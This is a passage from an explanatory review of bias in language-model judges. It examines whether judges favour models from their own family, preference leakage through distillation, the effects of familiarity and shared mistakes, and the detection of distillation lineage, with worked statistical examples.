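Evidence is similarly mixed on whether it helps to let the judge reason before its verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the harmful rate, and that models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates. When Roytburg and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step, the excess on maths problems rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen 2.5 7B and from −2.8 to 18.4 for the 14B version, though the figures without reasoning came from fewer than 30 wrong answers each. Both results could be right, because reasoning may help a judge solve the problem and so avoid ordinary mistakes, without reducing its preference for its own answer when it still gets the problem wrong.

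## Does a judge also favour other models of its family?

A judge that is kept from scoring its own answers may still score those of other models in its family, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment with fifteen oracles. It shows family preference if it rates those answers higher than their quality warrants.

As with self-preference, high scores for related models don't prove that a judge favours them. Researchers have tested for this bias in two main ways. Some measure quality separately, usually with human scores, and check whether the judge scores related models higher than that quality predicts. Others show the same answers to judges from several families and check whether an answer does better when the judge is related to the model that wrote it.

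### Adjusting for human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, tested three Claude models, two GPT models, two Llama 3 models and two Mistral models. Each of the nine answered 596 prompts, for a total of 5,364 answers, and then scored the answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and conciseness. Three trained human raters scored each answer on the same qualities, and the researchers took the average of the three as its true quality. They then fitted a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors adds to a judge's score:

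judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼS + γⱼ(own answer) + λ_F(relative's answer) + η_d + ε

- α is a starting value common to all scores.
- δⱼ is the leniency of judge j, which raises or lowers all its scores equally.
- S is the average human score, and βⱼ is how closely the judge follows it. If β is 0.8, an answer that people rate 0.10 higher gets 0.08 more from the judge.
- γⱼ is self-preference, the extra amount the judge gives its own answers.
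- λ_F is family preference, the extra amount that judges of family F give to answers by other models of that family. It doesn't apply to a judge's own answers, which keeps it separate from γ.
- η_d allows for qualities, such as conciseness, on which the model judges are generally more or less generous than people.
- ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

Suppose a judge scores an unrelated model's answer at 0.20 + 0.8S, where S is the rating people give it, and adds λ = 0.02 when the answer comes from a model in the judge's family. An unrelated model's answer that people rate 0.90 gets 0.92, and a relative's answer that people rate 0.95 gets 0.98. Of the 0.06 difference, 0.04 reflects quality and 0.02 is family preference.

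GPT and Claude judges gave their relatives higher scores than the human ratings predicted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, raised the scores of both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Llama and Mistral judges showed no such preference. The effects were small, but so were the differences between models, whose average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0. A 0.02 gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the self-preference Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured.

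The GPT result comes from only two models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, scoring each other's answers. HELM Instruct, an older dataset with human scores from crowd workers, offers some support. In that dataset, GPT-4 also favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only other model from its family.

The human scores are a noisy measure of quality. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, averaged only 0.28. All three raters agreed on 81% of ratings, but raters often agree by chance when most answers get similar marks. If the human scores don't capture all of a real difference in quality, the regression can attribute the rest to family. A judge would then appear biased towards relatives that write better than average and against relatives that write worse.

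Preferences that model judges share can also look like family preference. Suppose GPT, Llama and Mistral judges all rate GPT-4o's formatting higher than people do. The regression would then show family preference in GPT-3.5 Turbo, even if that judge favoured GPT-4o no more than the Llama judges did.

One of the study's checks helps with both problems by replacing the human scores with model scores. Spiliopoulou and colleagues set aside one family at a time to supply the reference scores, and test only the other families. With Mistral set aside, for instance, the average score from the Mistral judges becomes the measure of quality, and the test covers only Claude, GPT and Llama judges scoring Claude, GPT and Llama answers. Averaging all nine judges' scores would be circular, because a judge's bias towards its relatives would raise their reference scores, and the regression would count part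 of that bias as quality.

GPT and Claude judges still substantially favoured models from their own families. Shared taste is a less likely explanation here, because the reference score already includes any taste that the Mistral judges have in common with the others. Adjusting for answer length also barely changed the results.

### Keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge

Awuni and colleagues used a crossed design, in which every judge rates every generator, with models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Each prompt had four answers, one from each family, which made six pairs. A judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, so 194 prompts produced 9,312 judgements. They state that no judge rated its own answers, so any favouritism is towards another model in the judge's family.

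An answer scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders, so a verdict that flips when the order is swapped counts as a tie. A judge's support for a family is the average score it gives that family's answers. The results form a 4-by-4 matrix, with a row for each judge and a column for each generator family. The two scores in each comparison add up to 1, and each answer appears in three of the six pairs, so every row adds up to 2.

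The table shows how a judge's support for its own family differs from its support for the others (along a row), and how the support for one family differs between judges (down a column).

| Family | Support from its own judge | Own judge's average support for the other families | Row difference | Average support from the other judges | Column difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.160 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
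| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.057 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.056 | 0.509 | 0.034 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | 0.076 |

(Llama's column difference comes from unrounded figures.)

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620, which is 7.6 points above the 0.544 average from the other three judges. It scored Qwen's answers 16 points higher than those of the other three families, which averaged 0.460, but some of that gap may not be family preference, because the other judges also scored Qwen's answers higher than that.

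The Yi and Qwen judges each scored their own family's answers 7.6 points higher than the other judges did. For Yi's answers, the Yi judge gave 0.497 and the other judges gave 0.421. The Yi judge still looks almost perfectly impartial in the row comparison, which uses only one judge's scores, because it gave the other three families an average of 0.501. That comparison put the two judges 16 points apart because Qwen's answers were better.

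Awuni and colleagues show why with a little algebra. They write the support of judge j for family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

where b_c is how far the family's average support from all four judges lies above or below 0.5, and γ_jc is what judge j in particular adds. (This γ is different from the one in the regression above.) For family f, the two comparisons then work out as

row difference = 4/3 × (b_f + γ_ff)

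column difference = 4/3 × γ_ff

The factor of 4/3 arises because b sums to zero across the four families. If one family is 6 points above the overall average, the other three are on average 2 points below the overall average, so the gap between them is 8 points, which is 4/3 of 6. The same applies to γ.

Qwen's average support from all four judges was (0.620 + 3 × 0.544) / 4 = 0.563, so b is 0.063. Quality therefore accounts for 4/3 × 0.063, or 8.4 of the 16 points. Yi's average was 0.440, so b is −0.060, and the weakness of its answers takes away 8 points, hiding the whole preference. Across the four families, the row difference correlated at 0.95 with ability as a writer, estimated with the Bradley–Terry model. The column difference correlated at −0.24, which means little with only four families.

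The column difference averaged 6.7 points across the families, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. It was positive for every family, though for Llama it was 3.4 points, with an interval of 0.7 to 6.0.

This figure slightly overstates how much a judge favours a relative in a single comparison, because the other judges favour their own relatives too. Suppose every judge adds 5 points to its relative's chance of winning. Qwen's answers gain 5 points under the Qwen judge. Under each of the Llama, Gemma and Yi judges, they lose 5 points when the opponent is that judge's relative, which is one comparison in three, so they lose 1.7 points on average. The column difference is then 5 + 1.7 = 6.7 points, so the published average corresponds to a judge adding about 5 points to its relative's chance of winning each comparison.

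The size of the effect also depends on the analysis. Leaving out Qwen as a judge lowered the overall figure to 3.7 points, while leaving out any other judge gave 7.1 to 9.1. Across 72 versions of the analysis, which varied the prompt, judge size and handling of ties, the figure ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. It was 21.1 points on the pairs where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Awuni and colleagues don't treat that as a better estimate, partly because Qwen supplied far more of these pairs than Gemma, which changes the mix of judges.

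A rerun on a subset of the prompts, with the smaller model from each family as judge, gave 6.6 points. The rerun used the same answers, so if the smaller models had written them, it would measure self-preference rather than preference for other models in the family.

### What the human labels add

The researchers also checked the result against their human labels, using 248 pairs on which the two annotators they kept had agreed. On these pairs, sharing a family with the judge multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.45, or by 1.47 after adjustment for the human labels.

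The crossed design almost guarantees that adjusting for quality will barely change the estimate, so this result is less reassuring than it looks. All four judges see every pair, and exactly one of them is related to any given answer. Good and bad answers therefore face a related judge equally often, and even perfectly accurate quality labels would hardly change the estimate. The same is true of the paper's adjustments for Bradley–Terry ability and answer length. Adjusting for how predictable the text was to each judge, which does differ between judges, more than halved the effect.

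The column comparison also doesn't show which judge is right. If Yi's answers deserved a support of 0.497, the Yi judge would be accurate and the other three would be underrating them. Settling this with human labels would require checking whether a judge, when it disagrees with the human verdict, favours its relatives more often than it favours other models. Spiliopoulou's regression comes closer to this test, but Llama is the only family in both studies, and it showed no family preference in one and the smallest family preference in the other.

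### Compared with gaps on a leaderboard

A few points can matter near the top of a leaderboard. Awuni and colleagues took the ten highest-ranked models on AlpacaEval 2.0 as of 7 May 2026 and measured the gaps between neighbours in length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for answer length. The median gap was 1.09 points, and their 6.7 points exceeded eight of the nine gaps. The estimate of 5 points per comparison is still more than four times the median gap.

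They present this only as a comparison of scale, since support in a four-family panel isn't the same quantity as a win rate against one baseline. Family preference would also change the order of two neighbouring models only if the judge were related to just one of them, or favoured one more strongly. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, so a GPT model on that leaderboard might gain from being related to the judge, but it also competes against the judge's own answers. Family preference and self-preference would therefore have opposite effects on its win rate.

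### Weak and contrary results

The same model series can behave differently on another task. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) used three of them, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters wrote feedback on short stories, and larger models from the same three series judged it. Like Awuni's group, the researchers compared each family's win rate under its own judge with its average win rate under the other judges.

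| Family | Feedback on stories | Awuni's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | +3.8 points | +8.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 | +2.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | −2.8 points | +7.6 points |

The Qwen judge was harsher on its own family than the other judges were, and the average for the three families was only 1.2 points. Training may have contributed, because the researchers had rewarded some versions of all three generators for the same qualities, which could have made their styles more alike. Stahl and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so chance may also explain part of the difference. Even so, the results give evaluators reason not to assume that family preference is fixed and can be measured once and subtracted everywhere.

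Garg (2026) also found a weak effect with stories in a November 2026 experiment, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, which used judges trained to have different characters. A judge's character changed the scores it gave to identical stories, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family.

Benchmark designers sometimes test for family preference by regrading answers with a different judge. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026), a benchmark that tests understanding of a project's state, used GPT-5.6 Luna to grade two of its 18 question types, then repeated the grading with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both judges ranked five systems in the same order. In one comparison, answers from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored 12.2 points higher than GPT-written answers under the Claude judge. The gap was larger under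 the GPT judge, the opposite of what family preference would produce.

However, an unchanged ranking can hide a preference when the gaps between systems are wide. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports no consistent family advantage in agents that explain the inner workings of neural networks. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 judged agents built on four models and ranked them in the same order on task accuracy. But the GPT judge put the Gemini agent 12 points ahead of the GPT agent (0.85 to 0.73), while the Gemini judge put it 23 points ahead (0.90 to 0.67). Each judge scored its own family's agent higher than the other judge did, and the ranking stayed the same only because the Gemini agent was well ahead under both. On description quality, the difference was slightly reversed, with the Gemini agent leading by 12 points under the GPT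 judge and 9 under the Gemini judge.

### Judging with checklists, and judging captions

Clear criteria don't necessarily remove the problem. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges that answer a yes-or-no question about each criterion, such as whether a text contains no commas. A program can check these criteria, so the researchers knew which ones an answer had failed. They then calculated

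family ratio = rate of wrongly passing relatives' failures / rate of wrongly passing unrelated models' failures

If a judge wrongly passes 12% of its relatives' failures and 8% of unrelated models' failures, its ratio is 1.5. The self-preference ratio is calculated the same way, but with the judge's own failures in place of its relatives'. On instruction-following tasks, eleven of twelve judges had a self-preference ratio above 1, but the result was statistically significant for only two. On programming tasks, it was significant for most judges. Pombal and colleagues report similar results for families.

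A large self-preference ratio can come from very small error rates. GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20 on programming, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. A judge that wrongly passed 4% of its own failures and 0.2% of other models' would also have a ratio of 20. The direction of the bias can change with the task. The two Llama 4 judges had ratios of 1.17 and 1.34 on programming, but 0.80 and 0.71 on medical conversations, where they were stricter with their own answers than with those of unrelated models. The medical criteria were more subjective, and a majority vote of five model judges, rather than a program, determined the correct verdicts.

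Koyama, Wada and colleagues had twelve models caption 4,500 images and score all the captions (*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, 2026). They rescaled the scores for each judge to remove differences in leniency, then for each generator to remove differences in quality. A positive rescaled score therefore means that a judge rated a model's captions higher than the other judges tended to.

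Four of the twelve models contain a Qwen language model, including Molmo, which came from the Allen Institute for AI rather than Qwen's developer, Alibaba. Of the 12 results for one of these four judging another, nine were positive. If each sign were a coin toss, nine or more positives would occur about 7% of the time, so this evidence is only suggestive. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two of its successors. One reuses a component and training data from LLaVA-1.5, and the other was trained partly on captions generated by a model in the same line.

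Koyama and colleagues also found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which belong to different families. They couldn't determine the cause without details of the proprietary models' training data and designs. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree, through similar training data or through training on one another's outputs. If so, some of the "unrelated" models in these comparisons are distantly related to the judge, and the measured family preference is probably too low.

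## How does a judge's taste reach other models?

Judges usually aren't told which model wrote an answer, so any preference for a related model must be a response to the text. A model can pick up a judge's style by training on its outputs. A judge may also favour text because the wording is predictable to it, or accept another model's wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. These explanations overlap, and none requires the two models to come from the same company.

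### Training on a relative's outputs

Developers often train a new model (the student) on answers written by a stronger one (the teacher). If the teacher or a related model later judges the student, it may inflate the student's scores, a problem Li, Sun and colleagues call preference leakage. In their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, they had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each set of answers. They started from versions not yet trained to follow instructions, to avoid any style the students might already have picked up from other models.

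The three teachers then judged the students against each other. Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i, and let A(i) be that student's average win rate from the two judges being compared. The leakage score for teachers i and j is

score = ½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j)]

The Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini had these results on AlpacaEval:

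| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Average | 45.95% | 54.05% |

Each judge gave its own student 9.15 points more than the two judges' average for that student. That is 19.9% of the 45.95 average for GPT-4o's student and 16.9% of the 54.05 average for Gemini's, and the score is the mean of these percentages, 18.4%. When the two students are about evenly matched and there are no ties, the score is close to the percentage-point gap between the two judges' results for the same student, which here is 55.1 − 36.8 = 18.3.

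Averaged over Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the scores were:

| Teachers, who also judged | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both of the high-scoring pairs include Gemini. If every judge added a fixed number of points to its own student's win rate, the Mistral scores would imply about 20 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama. Three human annotators also compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Measured against their labels, Gemini's judgements again favoured its own students the most, and Llama's the least.

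But the bonus can't really be constant, and its size seems to depend on which two styles are competing. When Li, Sun and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge, it scored 10.4% when paired with GPT-4o and 11.8% when paired with Gemini. Given the estimates above, the first result would imply a bonus of about 7 points for Claude, and the second a penalty of about 8.

The score measures how far two judges disagree, so if both overrate the same student, their shared bias cancels out. The near-zero score for GPT-4o and Llama therefore doesn't prove that either judge is fair.

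#### How close the relationship has to be

Li, Sun and colleagues varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using Mistral student models and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, reusing the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers, using new prompts | 22.3% |
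| A model from the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but a different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o wrote the training answers for a second Mistral model. The second model never trained on GPT-4o's own text, yet the leakage was almost as large as before, so a style can evidently pass through an intermediate model.

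The 2.8% is harder to interpret. The judges in that test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were older and weaker as well as more distantly related. A judge that chooses at random in half its verdicts will show only half of any preference it has, and Xu and colleagues found GPT-3.5 Turbo close to random on some comparisons. Testing equally capable judges from different series would show whether the result comes from the judges' weakness or their more distant relation.

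Students can be affected even when only some of their training data comes from the judge. When Li, Sun and colleagues mixed the teachers' answers with human-written data or with answers from many other models, leakage rose with the teachers' share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. Smaller students generally had higher leakage scores, though not consistently. Among Qwen 2.5 students, the 3B model had the highest score (35.4%), above the 0.5B (31.1%) and 14B (27.9%) models. The researchers suggest that small models mainly learn surface features that recur in the training data, such as formatting.

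#### What the student learns from

The training method made a large difference. The 23.6% came from ordinary fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. Preference training, in which the teacher only picked the better of two existing answers and the student learned to favour the answers the teacher chose, gave 5.2%. Putting four of the teacher's answers in the student's prompt as examples, with no training, gave −2.7%.

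Leakage therefore seems to come mainly from imitating how the teacher writes. Preference training also passes on the teacher's taste, but a single choice between two answers carries much less information than a full answer.

Leakage also varied by subject. It was lowest on mathematical questions and higher on programming and writing questions, which fits the idea that a judge relies more on style when there is no single correct answer.

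#### Could the judges recognise their students?

The judges were poor at identifying their students' answers when asked directly. Their accuracy was 41% to 53% when they saw one answer and 30% to 52% when they chose between two. But BERT, a small language model trained to identify which of the three students wrote each answer, was right 82.4% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing.

BERT had learned from labelled examples of each student's writing, while the judges had to infer their students' styles without any. The result therefore shows that the students wrote in distinguishable styles, but not that BERT is better than GPT-4o at detecting style.

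One of the low scores may even show that the judge could tell the two styles apart. Llama chose its own student in only 29.8% of pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Unless many of its replies were unusable, it must have been attributing the styles to the wrong models.

#### Removing the style, or correcting the verdict

Li, Sun and colleagues tested whether the bias comes through style by having Qwen 3 8B rewrite the answers before they were judged. The rewrites changed the style, format or wording but kept the content. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 in place of Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

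| Answers judged | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Removing style roughly halved the leakage for one pair but lowered it by less than a quarter for the other. Some of the drop may come from the rewriting, because the same Qwen model rewrites every answer and probably makes each one sound a little like Qwen. Having Qwen rewrite the answers without telling it to remove a feature would measure this effect.

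The researchers also tried to correct GPT-4's verdicts on pairs that people had already labelled, involving models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, which learned from the outputs of OpenAI models. They measured

error bias = share of wrong verdicts when the other answer should win − share of wrong verdicts when the target's answer should win

If a judge wrongly picks the target in 30% of the first group and wrongly rejects it in 12% of the second, its error bias is 18 points. The measured bias started at 17.8 points. Telling the judge to be impartial raised it to 18.3 and paraphrasing raised it to 18.7, while step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. Estimating one overall correction from a separate set of examples raised it to 20.7. Only contextual calibration, which estimates a separate correction for each kind of comparison from similar examples, reduced it substantially, to 7.3.

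The paper's two descriptions of this test don't match. In one, a student of GPT-4 wrote one of the answers. In the other, GPT-4 wrote one answer and its student wrote the other. If the second description is right, the test would mostly measure GPT-4's preference for its own writing, so it's unclear how well the 7.3 figure applies to preference leakage. Contextual calibration also needs suitable examples for each kind of comparison, which an evaluator may not have.

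Evidence from real leaderboards is even more limited. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, which used GPT-4 as the judge, than on Chatbot Arena. Leakage would shift rankings in this direction, but three models can easily move by a place or two for other reasons.

### Familiar text

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Perplexity summarises how surprising the model finds a whole passage of n tokens:

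perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i. Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 50%, and 4 if every token has a probability of 25%. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, because it wrote the text by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probability.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour their own answers because those answers have lower perplexity, meaning that the judge assigns the text a higher probability. They sorted pairs of Chatbot Arena answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with users' votes. Most judges favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than users did. Once perplexity was taken into account, whether the judge had written the answer made little difference for four of the six models in the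 main analysis.

If that explanation is right, a judge should also favour the outputs of related models, and even those of unrelated models that write similarly. But Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test the explanation on GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges in the study, because they couldn't obtain its perplexities.

#### How much of family preference does familiarity account for?

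Awuni and colleagues applied the idea to their four-family panel, in which judges gave answers from related models 3 to 8 points more support than other judges did. They recorded the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, or typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%.

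They then added this measure to a regression that already adjusted for quality, length and style. The coefficient for sharing a family fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. Being related to the judge had multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.35, and with the measure added it multiplied them by 1.12. The remaining effect was statistically significant.

This doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Suppose a developer trains all its models to write bulleted lists and to rate them highly. A judge from that family will find lists from another model in the family predictable and will also score them well, but the high score could come entirely from its preference for lists. Making an answer more predictable in some other way might then not change the score.

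Likelihood is also a good indicator of family, because text from the judge's relatives is much more probable. Adding any such indicator to the regression can shrink the family coefficient, whether or not the judge responds to it. In a regression on odds, coefficients can also change when a new variable is added, even if that variable is unrelated to family, so the percentage drop doesn't measure how much of the family effect is caused by likelihood. Awuni and colleagues make a similar point and suggest a better test, which would vary an answer's predictability while keeping its quality the same.

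Many models open their answers in a habitual way, so with a limit of 400 characters, the measure may reflect those openings more than the rest of the text.

#### Bias that familiarity doesn't explain

Pombal and colleagues looked for self-preference among texts that were all highly predictable to the judge. They divided the outputs into quarters by perplexity and recalculated their self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio was 1.48 on programming tasks, 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on instruction-following. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, all three ratios should be close to 1.

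The programming result suggests that something other than predictability is involved, though its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.10 to 2.61. A judge's own code may also still have been more predictable than the other code in the same quarter. The other quarters can't settle the question, and in one the interval for programming runs from 0 to 44.

The judge's training is another possible cause. Chen, Wang and colleagues identify the data used in the later stages of a judge's training as a factor in self-preference. Two models that learned from the same examples of good answers could share a writing style and a standard of quality. That could make each model's text predictable to the other and also lead each to rate the other's text highly.

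### Similar mistakes

Two models can also agree because they have learned the same falsehoods, even if they write very differently. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes like their own.

Simply counting how often two models agree would exaggerate the similarity of strong models. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions. Goel and colleagues therefore use the formula for Cohen's kappa, but base the expected agreement on the two models' accuracy.

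For multiple-choice questions, observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to its own probabilities. If the first model gives two options 90% and 10%, and the second gives them 70% and 30%, observed agreement is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (k − 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and k is the number of options. The second term assumes that a model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. Two models that choose the same wrong answer therefore count as more alike than two that choose different wrong answers.

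Suppose the first option was correct in the example above. On a second question, the models give the first option probabilities of 80% and 60%, but the second option is correct. Observed agreement on that question is 0.56, which brings the average over both questions to 0.61. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. The similarity is (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.21. A similarity of zero would mean that the models agree no more than expected from their accuracy.

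#### From similarity to scores

Goel and colleagues used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. The models answered each question twice, once as multiple choice and once in their own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were. Nine judges then marked the written answers of 39 models right or wrong, without an answer key.

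Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

Accuracy could produce much of this correlation. A strong judge tends to resemble other strong models, and their answers deserve higher scores. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which measures how two things vary together after removing what a third predicts about each:

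partial r = (r_JS − r_JA × r_SA) / √((1 − r_JA²)(1 − r_SA²))

In an invented example, the judge's score has a correlation of 0.84 with similarity and 0.85 with accuracy, and similarity and accuracy have a correlation of 0.80. The partial correlation between score and similarity, controlling for accuracy, is then 0.51. The actual partial correlations ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B, and all nine were statistically significant.

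This adjustment depends on a measure of accuracy taken from the multiple-choice version, but the judges marked written answers. When five judges with access to the answer key marked the same written answers, the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models did better than their multiple-choice results suggested. Five of the nine judges in the main experiment were Qwen 2.5 or Gemma 2 models. Some of the apparent favouritism towards similar models, including Qwen 2.5 7B in the example, may therefore be credit for correct answers. Adjusting for the scores given with the answer key would be a more direct check.

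Goel and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and they regard this as an unsolved problem.

If judges do give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, the effect could extend well beyond models from the same family. In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. A strong judge may therefore share more errors with the strong models it judges than we would expect from models built by different companies.

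### Why a brand name is a poor guide to lineage

A model's name usually reflects who released it or which model it started from, but not everything it learned from. X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, for example, is a Qwen model trained on programming solutions from several models, including DeepSeek-R1, with prompts written by OpenAI's o3-mini. An evaluator who sorted models by name might mistake DeepSeek-R1 for an unrelated judge.

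In that case the developers described the training data. Most don't, so researchers have started trying to infer it from how models behave. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare a model with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher, they calculate

score = average log-probability of the teacher's text under the newer model − the same average under the earlier version

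Subtracting the earlier version matters because some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict. A teacher stands out if the newer model has improved much more at predicting its text than at predicting other teachers' text. The method picked the right teacher for all 19 models the researchers had trained themselves and for seven publicly released models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1.

These tests also show that training on another model's outputs can quickly change which text is predictable to a model. In one experiment, 32 training examples were enough to make the teacher's text stand out as predictable to a small Qwen model. The experiment didn't test whether the training also changed the model's verdicts as a judge.

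Rawat and colleagues then applied the method to models whose training is not fully public. Alibaba's QwQ-32B showed signs of having learned from DeepSeek-R1, which showed possible traces of OpenAI's o1 or an earlier version of QwQ. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, DeepSeek-R1 and the earlier QwQ ranked highest, but that result is very uncertain because the only earlier OpenAI model in the comparison was the much older GPT-2 XL. The researchers call all three findings preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and competes with Alibaba and DeepSeek.

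Deciding whether a model had any teacher is harder than picking the most likely one from a list. A cut-off chosen on the researchers' own models classified only 15 of 28 real-world cases correctly, little better than guessing. Refitting it on other models taught by DeepSeek-R1 raised the score to 26, but an evaluator investigating an unknown teacher wouldn't have such models. The method also failed completely when the researchers hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and used only its final answers. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, so the influence of these models may be the hardest to detect.

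Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster: A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, do without an earlier version by training comparison models, some on the suspected teacher's reasoning and some only on reference answers. Their test identified every student at a significance level of 0.02, but they tried only one teacher, Qwen 2.5 7B, and students based on Llama 3.2 3B.

Until such tests improve, evaluators can rarely establish that a judge and a generator are unrelated. Measuring how similar they are is easier. Awuni and colleagues recommend recording the probability a judge assigns to each answer, which requires access to those probabilities. The similarity measure from Goel and colleagues can work without them by treating each model's chosen option as certain, so evaluators can also use it on closed models.

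## Can shared lineage inflate the generation-evaluation correlation?

Shared lineage can inflate the correlation if being related to the oracle helps a model both generate outputs the oracle prefers and predict its verdicts. This raises both of the model's scores, so the generation and evaluation rankings agree more than they would from model quality alone. However, the scores published by Liu and colleagues suggest that this effect explains little of the 0.971 correlation they report on Arena-Hard.

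### How closeness raises both scores

Suppose each model has a quality q and a closeness to the oracle s, and both of its scores depend on them in the same way:

generation score = 0.8q + bs + noise

judging score = 0.8q + bs + noise

Here q and s are independent of each other and each has a variance of 1. The two noise terms are separate, and each has a variance of 0.36. The number b sets how much closeness matters. Each score then has a variance of 0.64 + b² + 0.36, or 1 + b². The scores have only quality and closeness in common, so their covariance is 0.64 + b². This gives

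correlation between the two scores = (0.64 + b²) / (1 + b²)

correlation of either score with quality = 0.8 / √(1 + b²)

| b | Correlation between the scores | Correlation of each score with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 | 0.51 |

As b rises from 0 to 0.4, the two scores agree more, but each becomes a worse guide to quality. An evaluator who sees only their correlation would think the evaluation had improved.

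Closeness to the oracle inflates the correlation only if it raises both scores. A model trained on the oracle's answers might learn to write like the oracle without learning to judge like it. If b is 0.4 for writing and 0 for judging, the correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.59, because closeness adds noise to the writing score alone.

A correlation that is already high also leaves less room for inflation. Closeness would have to account for 70% of the variance in both scores to raise the correlation from 0.90 to 0.97, and still 40% to raise it from 0.95 to 0.97.

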